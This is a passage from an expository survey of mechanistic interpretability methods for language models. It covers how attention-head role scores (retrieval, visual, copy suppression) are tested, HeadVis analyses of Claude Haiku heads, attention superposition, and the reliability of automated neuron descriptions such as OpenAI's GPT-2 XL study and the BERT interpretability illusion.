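There is also a risk of circularity, because LOCOS selects heads that push the output towards the answer, and removing them might lower the answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues tested this by removing the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the passage. The models answered about as well as before. This only partly answers the objection, because a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the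 passage, and removing such a head should not hurt performance.

Gema and colleagues also tried activation patching on one head at a time in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They copied a head's activation from a run with an intact passage into a run with the passage removed or scrambled, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. The top ten heads by patching and the top ten by LOCOS had only two heads in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Patching includes effects that pass through later layers, but it can underestimate a head's importance when other heads do the same job. They conclude that the top LOCOS heads matter as a group but may not each be important individually.

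### How the attending token changes which visual heads are found

Vision-language models turn an image into a sequence of tokens and process them together with the text. Researchers look for "visual heads" by measuring how much attention each head gives to the part of the image that a question is about. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (October 2026), Kadir and Sonntag tested how much the result depends on the details of the score.

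For a set of attending tokens $Q$ and the image tokens $T$ of the relevant region, the score for one image is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in T} a_{ij}$$

Earlier studies had chosen $Q$ differently. Gandikota and Bau, who called the heads they selected gaze heads, used the last token of the prompt. Park and colleagues, who looked for visual retrieval heads, used the tokens of the question or of the model's answer. Their prompts also differed. Gandikota and Bau asked what was happening in a numbered panel of a comic strip, while Park and colleagues used requests such as finding a truck.

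Kadir and Sonntag combined these choices in all 12 possible ways, with comic panels or photographs as the images, and selected the top 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B for each combination. The table shows how many of the 100 heads remained selected when one choice changed.

| What changed | Heads in common, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of images | – | 96–99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 | 78–91 |
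| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attending tokens | 49 | 36–79 |

Changing only the attending tokens typically replaced half of the 100 heads. The lists are still clearly related, since two random sets of 100 would have about nine heads in common. The scores were also very stable when only the sample changed, so two scores can each give a consistent list and still disagree about which heads are the visual ones.

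### Whether the model needs those heads

Kadir and Sonntag then stopped each set of 100 heads from attending to the image and gave the model multiple-choice questions about photographs. Their necessity score is the resulting fall in the probability of the correct answer, minus the fall when the photograph was unrelated to the question. Without intervention, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.995.

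The table gives the scores for heads selected using photographs. The last two columns show the results when the researchers blocked only some tokens from attending to the image in these heads.

| Question used to select heads | Attending tokens used to select heads | Blocked everywhere | Blocked only at the question and options | Blocked only at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | Question | 0.126 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
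| Describe a numbered panel | Question | 0.036 | 0.049 | −0.001 |
| Find an object | Last token | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.003 |
| Describe a numbered panel | Last token | −0.002 | 0.002 | −0.001 |

The model needed the heads selected by attention from the question, especially when asked to find an object, but not those selected by attention from the last token. The columns on blocking suggest that this is because the question and option tokens collect the relevant information from the image, and the last token can then get it from them. A score based only on the last token's attention would miss the earlier transfer.

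The amount of attention a head gives the image doesn't explain the effect on its own. The 100 heads with the most overall attention on image tokens had a necessity score of −0.002. Intervening on the best set still left the correct answer with a probability of about 0.88, so the model could get most of the information in other ways. On a harder test with four photographs in a grid, hiding only the relevant photograph from the best set lowered performance by 0.333 more than hiding another one, out of a possible 0.716.

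The pattern held only partly in other models. Heads selected by attention from the question while the model was finding an object were also necessary in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with smaller scores of 0.054 and 0.029. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, one set selected by attention from the last token scored nearly as high, at 0.024. In Qwen3.5-9B, the last-token set scored 0.223 on a different group of benchmarks, about the same as the sets selected from the question or the answer.

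### Mean attention and "causal mediation" on mixed documents

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) uses attention heads to find which passages and images in a long document support an answer. It compares two ways of ranking the 1,536 heads of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. Mean attention scoring divides a head's average attention to the evidence by its average attention to the whole document. What the paper calls causal mediation analysis replaces the evidence with material from another document and measures how much the head's attention to those positions falls. Both scores are lower for heads that spread their attention widely.

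The name of the second score is misleading. Causal mediation analysis in interpretability usually changes a component's activation and measures the effect on the model's output. Here the intervention changes only the document, and the score depends only on the head's attention. The score improves on the plain average by excluding attention that the head would give to a position regardless of its content. But a head could still score well even if later layers ignore the head's output.

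The two scores give different estimates of how many heads text and images share. The top 20 heads for text and the top 20 for images have 11 in common under the mediation score and seven under mean attention. Among the top four, mean attention gives the larger overlap, with two shared heads compared with one under the mediation score. The paper chose the mediation score partly because it favours shared heads, but a larger overlap doesn't show that the model uses those heads.

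The selected heads' attention identified evidence better than prompting the same model to name its sources. It gave F1 scores of 0.596 for text, 0.776 for images and 0.582 for answers that needed both, compared with 0.485, 0.617 and 0.493 for prompting. These scores depend only on whether the heads attend to the right place, so they don't test whether the model needs the heads to produce the answer.

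### What a role score needs to be compared with

To show that the model uses a high-scoring head for its supposed role, a researcher has to ablate that head and compare the damage with what happens when other heads are ablated. The choice of comparison heads can determine the result.

Kadir and Sonntag found the clearest example in steering, a second test that earlier work had used to support claims about visual heads. Steering forces a set of heads to attend to one region of an image. With four photographs in a grid, the steering score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the right photograph, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. The set with the highest necessity score in the table above scored 0.148 on steering, while random heads from the same layers averaged 0.147.

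Individual random sets varied from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing the selected heads with just one random set, as both earlier studies had done, could have given very different results depending on the set. None of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than 20 random sets from the same layers. Here too, the result depended on the control. Four of the selected sets beat all 20 random sets when Kadir and Sonntag also matched the random heads by how much they attended to images.

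These results come from very strong steering, which completely overrides the heads' normal attention. In a small pilot with weaker steering, the two sets of heads selected from the question while finding an object scored 0.869 and 0.789, above all five of their random sets. The results with strong steering may therefore mainly show that almost any head can pass on information about a region if a researcher forces its attention there.

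The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With one random set, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5. With 20, it is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test. But Kadir and Sonntag had 12 settings, and correcting for that many tests requires a p-value below about 0.0042. They therefore compared each of the two strongest sets with 250 random sets on necessity. Both did better than all 250, which gives a p-value of 1/251 (about 0.004), or 0.048 after the correction.

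Random heads should come from the same layers as the selected heads, because removing heads may do more damage in some parts of a model than in others. Gema and colleagues drew their random heads from the whole model, although LOCOS tends to select heads in late layers. In Qwen3-8B, the ten groups of heads that LOCOS scored highest were all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. Their comparison therefore doesn't rule out that removing 50 other heads from those layers would also do a lot of damage.

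Tests on other tasks partly fill this gap. Gema and colleagues removed the top LOCOS heads and found that the models could still do simple sums and recall which country a city is in, so the ablation hadn't damaged them in general. Kadir and Sonntag checked for general damage by blocking the image for sets of heads with no special visual role, including three whole layers and 400 random heads. These sets had necessity scores of at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the best selected set.

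Held-out tasks should also include some that require the heads' supposed role, because a score may pick out heads that matter only for the test used to compute it. In Qwen3-8B, removing 50 LOCOS heads reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires following an object's movements through a long story. Removing random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

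LOCOS's advantage over the older score was less consistent on these tasks, with removal of LOCOS heads causing the largest drop in only six of the 12 combinations. On MuSiQue, removing heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' retrieval score caused a larger drop than removing LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1, perhaps because questions that combine several facts need literal copying as well as interpretation.

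## Attention heads studied over all kinds of text

Induction and retrieval scores come from texts that researchers chose to bring out one behaviour, so they don't show what a head does on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool for examining heads on a broad dataset. They tried it on four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic language model. One head did several unrelated things, and another seemed to do one thing much broader than its label. Both cases raise the question of whether a head is the right unit to score.

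### From a scatter plot to a single head

HeadVis starts with a scatter plot in which each point is a head. The user chooses what the axes and colours represent, such as the head's layer or a metric. The code in Anthropic's *headvis* repository includes an induction score, a previous-token score and the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. The code calculates all its metrics from attention scores or weights, so none measures what a head writes.

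Luger and colleagues use the metrics only to find promising heads, because heads with extreme values often do something interpretable. The user then opens a head and looks at its attention on texts from the dataset. The code samples texts from ten bands of activation strength, so the user sees texts that activate the head weakly as well as those that activate it most strongly. The code ignores the first position when looking for a head's largest weight, presumably because attention sinks would otherwise fill the display.

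In June 2026, the interpretability website Neuronpedia added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) shows how to find an induction head in a small Qwen model by sorting its 192 heads by induction score.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention weight shows that a head attended to a token but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed the method that HeadVis uses to investigate the reason. They write the residual stream at each token as a sum of features from a sparse dictionary, plus a constant and an error. Let $c_{f,i}$ be the activation of feature $f$ at token $i$, and let $d_f$ be the feature's direction. Ignoring normalisation, the score before the softmax is

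$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{f}\sum_{g} c_{f,i}\,c_{g,j}\,(d_f W_Q)\cdot(d_g W_K) + \text{constant and error terms}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the attending token with a feature at the attended-to token. The terms add up exactly to the score, so a researcher can list them by size and read the largest.

One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". Two separate pairs of features contribute to the attention on "Sue". The table uses invented numbers to show the pattern.

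| Feature at the attending token | Paired with "token after 'Mary'" | Paired with "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.1 | 2.0 |

These terms sum to 5.2, but the total doesn't show that the head attends to "Sue" partly because of the exact word and partly because of the kind of name.

The method explains scores rather than attention weights because the softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores. If "Sue" scores 5.2 and the only other token scores 3.2, "Sue" gets a weight of 0.88. If the other token also scores 5.2, "Sue" gets 0.5, although the terms in its own score haven't changed. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could use this dependence to attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise. They would miss such a rule because they study one pair of tokens at a time.

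Kamath and colleagues tested some of their explanations by intervention. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", they removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally". The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". The removal had to cover roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

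### A head that matches by sound

The first of the four heads is an induction head that also works on rhyme. In one poem, it attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't appeared before, so this can't be ordinary induction. In the largest pair of features, the attending token's feature is for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the attended-to token's feature is for a line break after an "ee" sound.

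HeadVis can also break down the head's output by feature. This head reads a feature for a line break and writes a feature that makes the model predict a line break. An ordinary induction head copies in the same way, so this head is unusual only in its matching.

The induction score requires the same token to appear twice, so it reflects the literal induction this head does but not its linking of "gleam" to "dream". Calculating the score on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens, as HeadVis does, doesn't solve this problem. Luger and colleagues found literal copying mostly in early layers and looser matching in middle layers, including heads that match translations, opposites or family relationships. A low induction score is therefore weak evidence that a middle-layer head doesn't do induction.

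### One head with three behaviours

Earlier work had identified the second head as measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On the broad dataset, it also linked the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year, since the tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776".

The three patterns in the text might still reflect a single behaviour of the head, so Luger and colleagues looked at its internal vectors. They collected queries, keys and writes for the pairs of tokens with the largest write norms, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. All three sets separated into clusters that matched the patterns. The clusters could be misleading, because the directions with the most variation needn't affect attention. But together with the patterns in the text, they are good evidence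 that the head is polysemantic.

Even the head's behaviour for years was narrower than its examples and feature pairs suggested. Both pointed to a range of 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a single fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The cut-off might differ in another prompt, but they couldn't have predicted it from the head's attention patterns or feature pairs.

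They chose this head because its behaviours separated cleanly, so it is weak evidence of how common such heads are. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, measured how much of each feature's direction belonged to each head, and inspected the ten features most tied to each head. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads, or about 130, have several unrelated roles. That estimate depends on people judging whether ten features are related, which can be hard, as the third head in HeadVis shows.

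### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues found heads that help Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. These heads match a feature for being about to give an answer with a feature that marks the correct answer. The team tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. They warned that their labels described what the heads did on the prompt they studied, and that they didn't expect the heads to do only that on other prompts.

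Luger and colleagues studied one answer-selection head further. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active when the model classified a text's sentiment or continued a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it matched something the model was about to mention with a place the model had marked as relevant, and copied the content from there. But the features were different, and the feature for answering a multiple-choice question was never active together with the one that marked relevant content in the sentiment task.

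Principal component analysis didn't help because the head's vectors formed one continuous cloud, so Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, in many other contexts. These features are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together, so the head treats them as similar. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

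They think the answer-selection head probably does one general thing, although they aren't fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text. A description like "copy whatever is relevant" is so broad that few examples could contradict it.

### The item that doesn't belong

The fourth head mostly links places, but also some people and sports teams. It attended to Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", which seemed odd at first because he is better known as a Net. Luger and colleagues then wrote sentences with one item out of place. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries.

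They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. By chance, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's query and key matrices explain the result. Luger and colleagues compared vectors for countries and cities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. After they subtracted each group's average, a country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

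The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region. Luger and colleagues concluded that they had found part of what the head does with places but couldn't cleanly separate this part from the rest.

### How "a" came to carry information about Zambia

In one text, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, though nothing in the two words explains the connection.

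The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country mentioned. When Luger and colleagues split the attention score into feature pairs, the largest pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". This looked like the same preference for things that don't fit together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10.

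The Zambian feature must have come from elsewhere in the text, and the only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues looked for heads that linked "a" to this word and found one in an earlier layer. This head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote into the stream at "a" exactly the Zambian features that the later head responds to.

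An induction head also depends on what an earlier head wrote, but in that case the text itself makes the connection plausible. Here a heat map would link "Ivory" to "a" without showing that Zambia was involved.

The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 is weaker evidence than it seems, because replacing Ivory Coast with almost any country reduced the attention a lot. The median weight with the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Zambia reduced it further than most, which supports the explanation, but comparing 0.08 with 0.27 better measures how much the match with Zambia mattered. The researchers identified the earlier head from its attention and what it writes, and this evidence doesn't include an ablation.

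### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to describe everything that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small does. Earlier researchers had noticed this head because it lowered the logit of the correct name in indirect object identification.

In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it already appears in the text. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It would also explain why some heads in Olsson and colleagues' larger models find repeated patterns but have negative copying scores. Among the heads McDougall and colleagues compared, this one ranked first both for suppressing names and for suppressing repeated random tokens, so researchers had been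 studying the same behaviour under two different labels.

They first sampled ordinary web text from the 5% of cases where the head helped most. Those cases accounted for half of its total benefit, and 80% of the sampled ones fitted their definition of copy suppression.

Next they examined the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, if the head attended to the token, that token would be among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7%, a query representing the token as a prediction matched the token's own key better than any other token's key. These tests use idealised inputs, each representing only one token.

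The main test removed everything from the head except copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues split the head's write into one vector for each attended-to token, which only works if the token pairs are kept separate. They made two changes:

- They kept only the part of each vector that lowers the logit of the attended-to token.
- They replaced the vectors with averages, except for the 5% of attended-to tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point.

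They then compared the damage with that from replacing the head's whole direct effect by its average. They measured damage as the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions are unchanged:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean KL divergence with only copy suppression kept}}{\text{mean KL divergence with the head's direct effect averaged}}$$

If replacing the whole direct effect with its average caused a divergence of 0.10, and keeping copy suppression reduced that to 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect. The actual result was 76.9%, but it varied considerably with the method.

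| What the researchers restricted | Measure of damage | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and attended-to tokens | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Writes only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Attended-to tokens only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Writes and attended-to tokens | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Writes and attended-to tokens | Average absolute change in loss | 45% |
| The query, using only the predicted tokens' directions | KL divergence | 25% |
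| The query, adding related words and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

The gap between 82% and 45% arises because the head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better, so the effects cancel. The absolute measure is stricter because it requires the explanation to get individual predictions right.

The 76.9% is also less impressive when compared with other heads' scores. Many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% on the same test, even though copy suppression isn't thought to be their role. This head did score higher than all of them.

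The 25% in the table shows where the explanation is weakest. According to the explanation, the head finds a token because the model is predicting it, but most of the head's effect disappeared when the query contained only that prediction. McDougall and colleagues raised the figure to 61% by including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting two corrections for every token in the vocabulary. They couldn't identify what else in the query mattered.

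The remainder may also be copy suppression. Among 6,000 cases, the 61% version failed worst on 57, and 39 of those involved strong attention to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think these are mostly copy suppression that their restricted query failed to detect. The head also suppresses close variants of the word it attends to, which the simple description leaves out.

A head can also suppress copying without distinguishing true statements from false ones. Campregher et al., in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, studied heads that seemed to favour true facts over false statements in a prompt. They found that these heads suppress copying in general, so strengthening them could also suppress correct facts. The heads' behaviour also varied with the subject matter.

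### Attention superposition

A head can be too large a unit of analysis if it does several jobs, or too small if it shares one job with other heads. The second possibility is called attention superposition, in which the model would implement more attention behaviours than it has heads by spreading each behaviour across a combination of heads.

A polysemantic head isn't necessarily in superposition. Luger and colleagues note that a neuron writes along only one line, so if it has several meanings, later units need other neurons to tell them apart. But the line-width head could write about years in one direction and line breaks in another, and later units could tell them apart without other heads. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head is in superposition.

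The first toy example turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic had trained a small model on rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A single head that attends to 0 collects the same value vector in both cases, so its output can't determine which number to predict. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes how two heads can implement many such rules. The first attends to the current token and always predicts as if 0 had appeared. The second attends to 0 if it appeared and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output.

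The two heads together implement a condition that neither implements alone. When 0 is absent, both have large direct effects that cancel out, so scoring either head separately would be misleading. But this mechanism is simpler than storing many behaviours in overlapping combinations, and the Anthropic team were no longer sure it counted as superposition. Models trained on the task also divide the rules between the heads less neatly.

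A later toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave a clearer example by packing five attention behaviours into two heads. The packing worked only when each behaviour moved little information. The model received the five attention patterns ready-made and learned how to mix them, whereas a real head has to produce its own pattern through a softmax.

Evidence from trained models is mostly indirect. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) points to the many heads that seem to do the same thing, such as several induction heads in one model, but these could equally be redundant. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers preliminary evidence from a small transformer whose heads have the same attention pattern on average but can differ a lot on individual sequences. The heads' combined effect is also not the sum of their individual effects.

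In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues became more confident that models have attention superposition, both within and across layers, after finding that their replacement layer did worse when each feature had to use a single head. A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, wrote that they suspected that attention superposition occurs but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They also doubted whether the toy models capture anything that happens in real heads.

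These positions differ partly in what they count as evidence. A replacement layer can show that combinations of heads describe a layer more efficiently. Luger and colleagues want a specific behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear from several together. They exclude the group of heads Haiku uses to place line breaks, because each head is interpretable by itself.

### Smaller units with one number each

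He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained replacement attention layers in which each head can write in only one direction. Each replacement layer has about 6,000 heads for Pythia-160M, whose original layers have 12, and about 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose original layers have 32. Only 64 or 128 of the replacement heads are active at any token.

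Because each replacement head writes along a fixed line, one number determines its write, as with a neuron. If $v_j$ is now a single number for the attended-to token, the head's activation is

$$z_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The separate terms still show which tokens supplied the information. In Llama's replacement, for example, three heads read the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits of 4, 5 or 6, and one to final digits of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

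He and colleagues found that about 25% of their replacement heads correspond to several original heads, which they count as evidence for attention superposition. One of these replacement heads predicts a repeated "you" and draws almost equally on two heads in Pythia's layer 5. But both are recognisable induction heads, so this example wouldn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard.

The replacement can also split up a single behaviour. Copying any repeated token requires writing in many directions, so a head restricted to one direction can handle only a small part of it. In Pythia, He and colleagues found separate induction heads for "you", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Luger and colleagues suggest that such cases might be easier to understand as one behaviour. Describing what that behaviour writes would again take more than one number.

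## Neuron activations and the descriptions written from them

A neuron's activation determines what it writes at a token, but an activation of 8 on the word "Tuesday" doesn't show what the neuron generally responds to or how its output changes the prediction. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect the texts on which its activation is highest and look for a pattern. Since 2023 they have also used language models to write descriptions of these patterns, which has produced enough descriptions to test how reliable the method is.

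### Why a neuron and not some other direction

The activations of the neurons in an MLP layer form a vector, and each neuron is one axis of the space it lies in. A researcher could measure the vector along any other direction, for example by adding two neurons' activations. The main reason to prefer single neurons is that the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

If we ignore normalisation, no axis in the residual stream is special. We could rotate the axes and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, and the model would make the same predictions with different numbers in the stream. This doesn't work inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

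Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs of 3 and −3, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the inputs become about 4.24 and 0. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −3. The second activation is now −3 instead of 0, so the rotated layer computes a different function.

This gives training a reason to line concepts up with neurons, but it doesn't show that training does so.

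### Reading a neuron from its top examples

To interpret a neuron, a researcher runs the model on a large collection of texts, records the neuron's activation on every token, and displays the texts with the highest values. Some neurons seem very easy to interpret from these texts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* shows three neurons that are most active on places in Canada, Japan and Latin America respectively.

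These top examples can be unrepresentative. Suppose a neuron activates at 5 on 1% of tokens, all in medical texts, and at 1 on half of the remaining tokens. Every top example would be medical, but about 90% of the neuron's total activation would come from other tokens.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, as the explainer and applied the procedure to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

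*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team produced and scored its neuron descriptions. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and found the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 received these excerpts with the activation of every token and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then received only the description and new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between these simulated activations and the real ones.

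For example, GPT-4 might describe a neuron as responding to "days of the week and times of day". The activations below are invented.

| | "We" | "met" | "on" | "Tuesday" | "morning" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation, $a$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated activation, $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| $(a-\bar a)(s-\bar s)$ | 6 | 6 | 0 | 42 | −4 | |

The products in the last row sum to 50. The squared differences from the mean sum to 48 for the real activations and 80 for the simulated ones, so the score is

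$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(s-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2\,\sum (s-\bar s)^2}} = \frac{50}{\sqrt{48\times 80}} \approx 0.81$$

The description is wrong about two of the five tokens. It predicts a response to "morning" that doesn't occur and misses the weak response to "on". It still gets a high score because "Tuesday" contributes 42 of the 50.

Most real scores were far lower. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the study's data, gives an average of 0.15. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a linear prediction accounts for, so a description with that score accounts for about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activation. OpenAI's summary of the study, which has the same title as the study, reports over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and describes most of them as "not very interesting". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language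 Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total.

Scores fell in deeper layers and were much worse for larger models. They rose slowly with more capable explainers. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low. The prompt format doesn't seem to be the main problem. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler ways of showing the excerpts and activations. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the best raised the average score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the original format and all four alternatives scored between 0.119 and 0.124. Lee and colleagues simulated activations with a different model than OpenAI did, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

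Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that would be easier to describe than neurons. They started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe them, and adjusted each direction to raise its score. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that these directions reached an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search optimised this same score, which partly explains the high average. Even so, the layer contains directions that are much easier to describe than a typical neuron, despite the special role of the neuron axes.

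### What a high score leaves open

OpenAI says only that a description with a score of at least 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", according to GPT-4. Huang and colleagues show why it may not cover much else. The score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if a scored excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

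$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

The description would therefore almost certainly get a perfect score, even though it is wrong for half of the years it names. Random excerpts also rarely contain the things a neuron responds to weakly or only occasionally.

The score also does not measure the neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. Its activations, and so its description, would be the same in either case.

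Bills and colleagues proposed a second score that does involve the output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean divergence with simulated activations}}{\text{mean divergence with the neuron's average activation}}$$

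A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team mostly used the correlation because ablation scoring took a lot of compute and the two gave similar results. But even a perfect ablation score would show only that GPT-4 can predict when the neuron is active. The description would still leave out the neuron's effects on later layers and the output.

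### One BERT neuron, three apparent meanings

Top examples can also mislead because they all come from one dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the pattern in the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT's final layer changed with the dataset. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, such as a meeting about a football stadium. Those from novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

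Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested whether this was common. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences from four datasets without knowing whether each set held a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets and 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets.

They also sorted sentences along random directions, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to have something in common. The four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space (a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy), so the top examples from each dataset have different things in common. A pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents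 that pattern.

However, these "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, not neurons in an MLP. No nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, so we wouldn't expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The experiment is a strong reason to check a description on several datasets, but it doesn't show that MLP neurons are no more meaningful than random directions.

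*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next token may avoid the illusion, because they should promote that token whatever the topic. Its top examples come from a broad collection of texts, and each set has examples from at least two of the collection's sources. This reduces the risk, but two sources could still share a narrow kind of text.

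### Testing the descriptions for errors

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those passages fitted the description.

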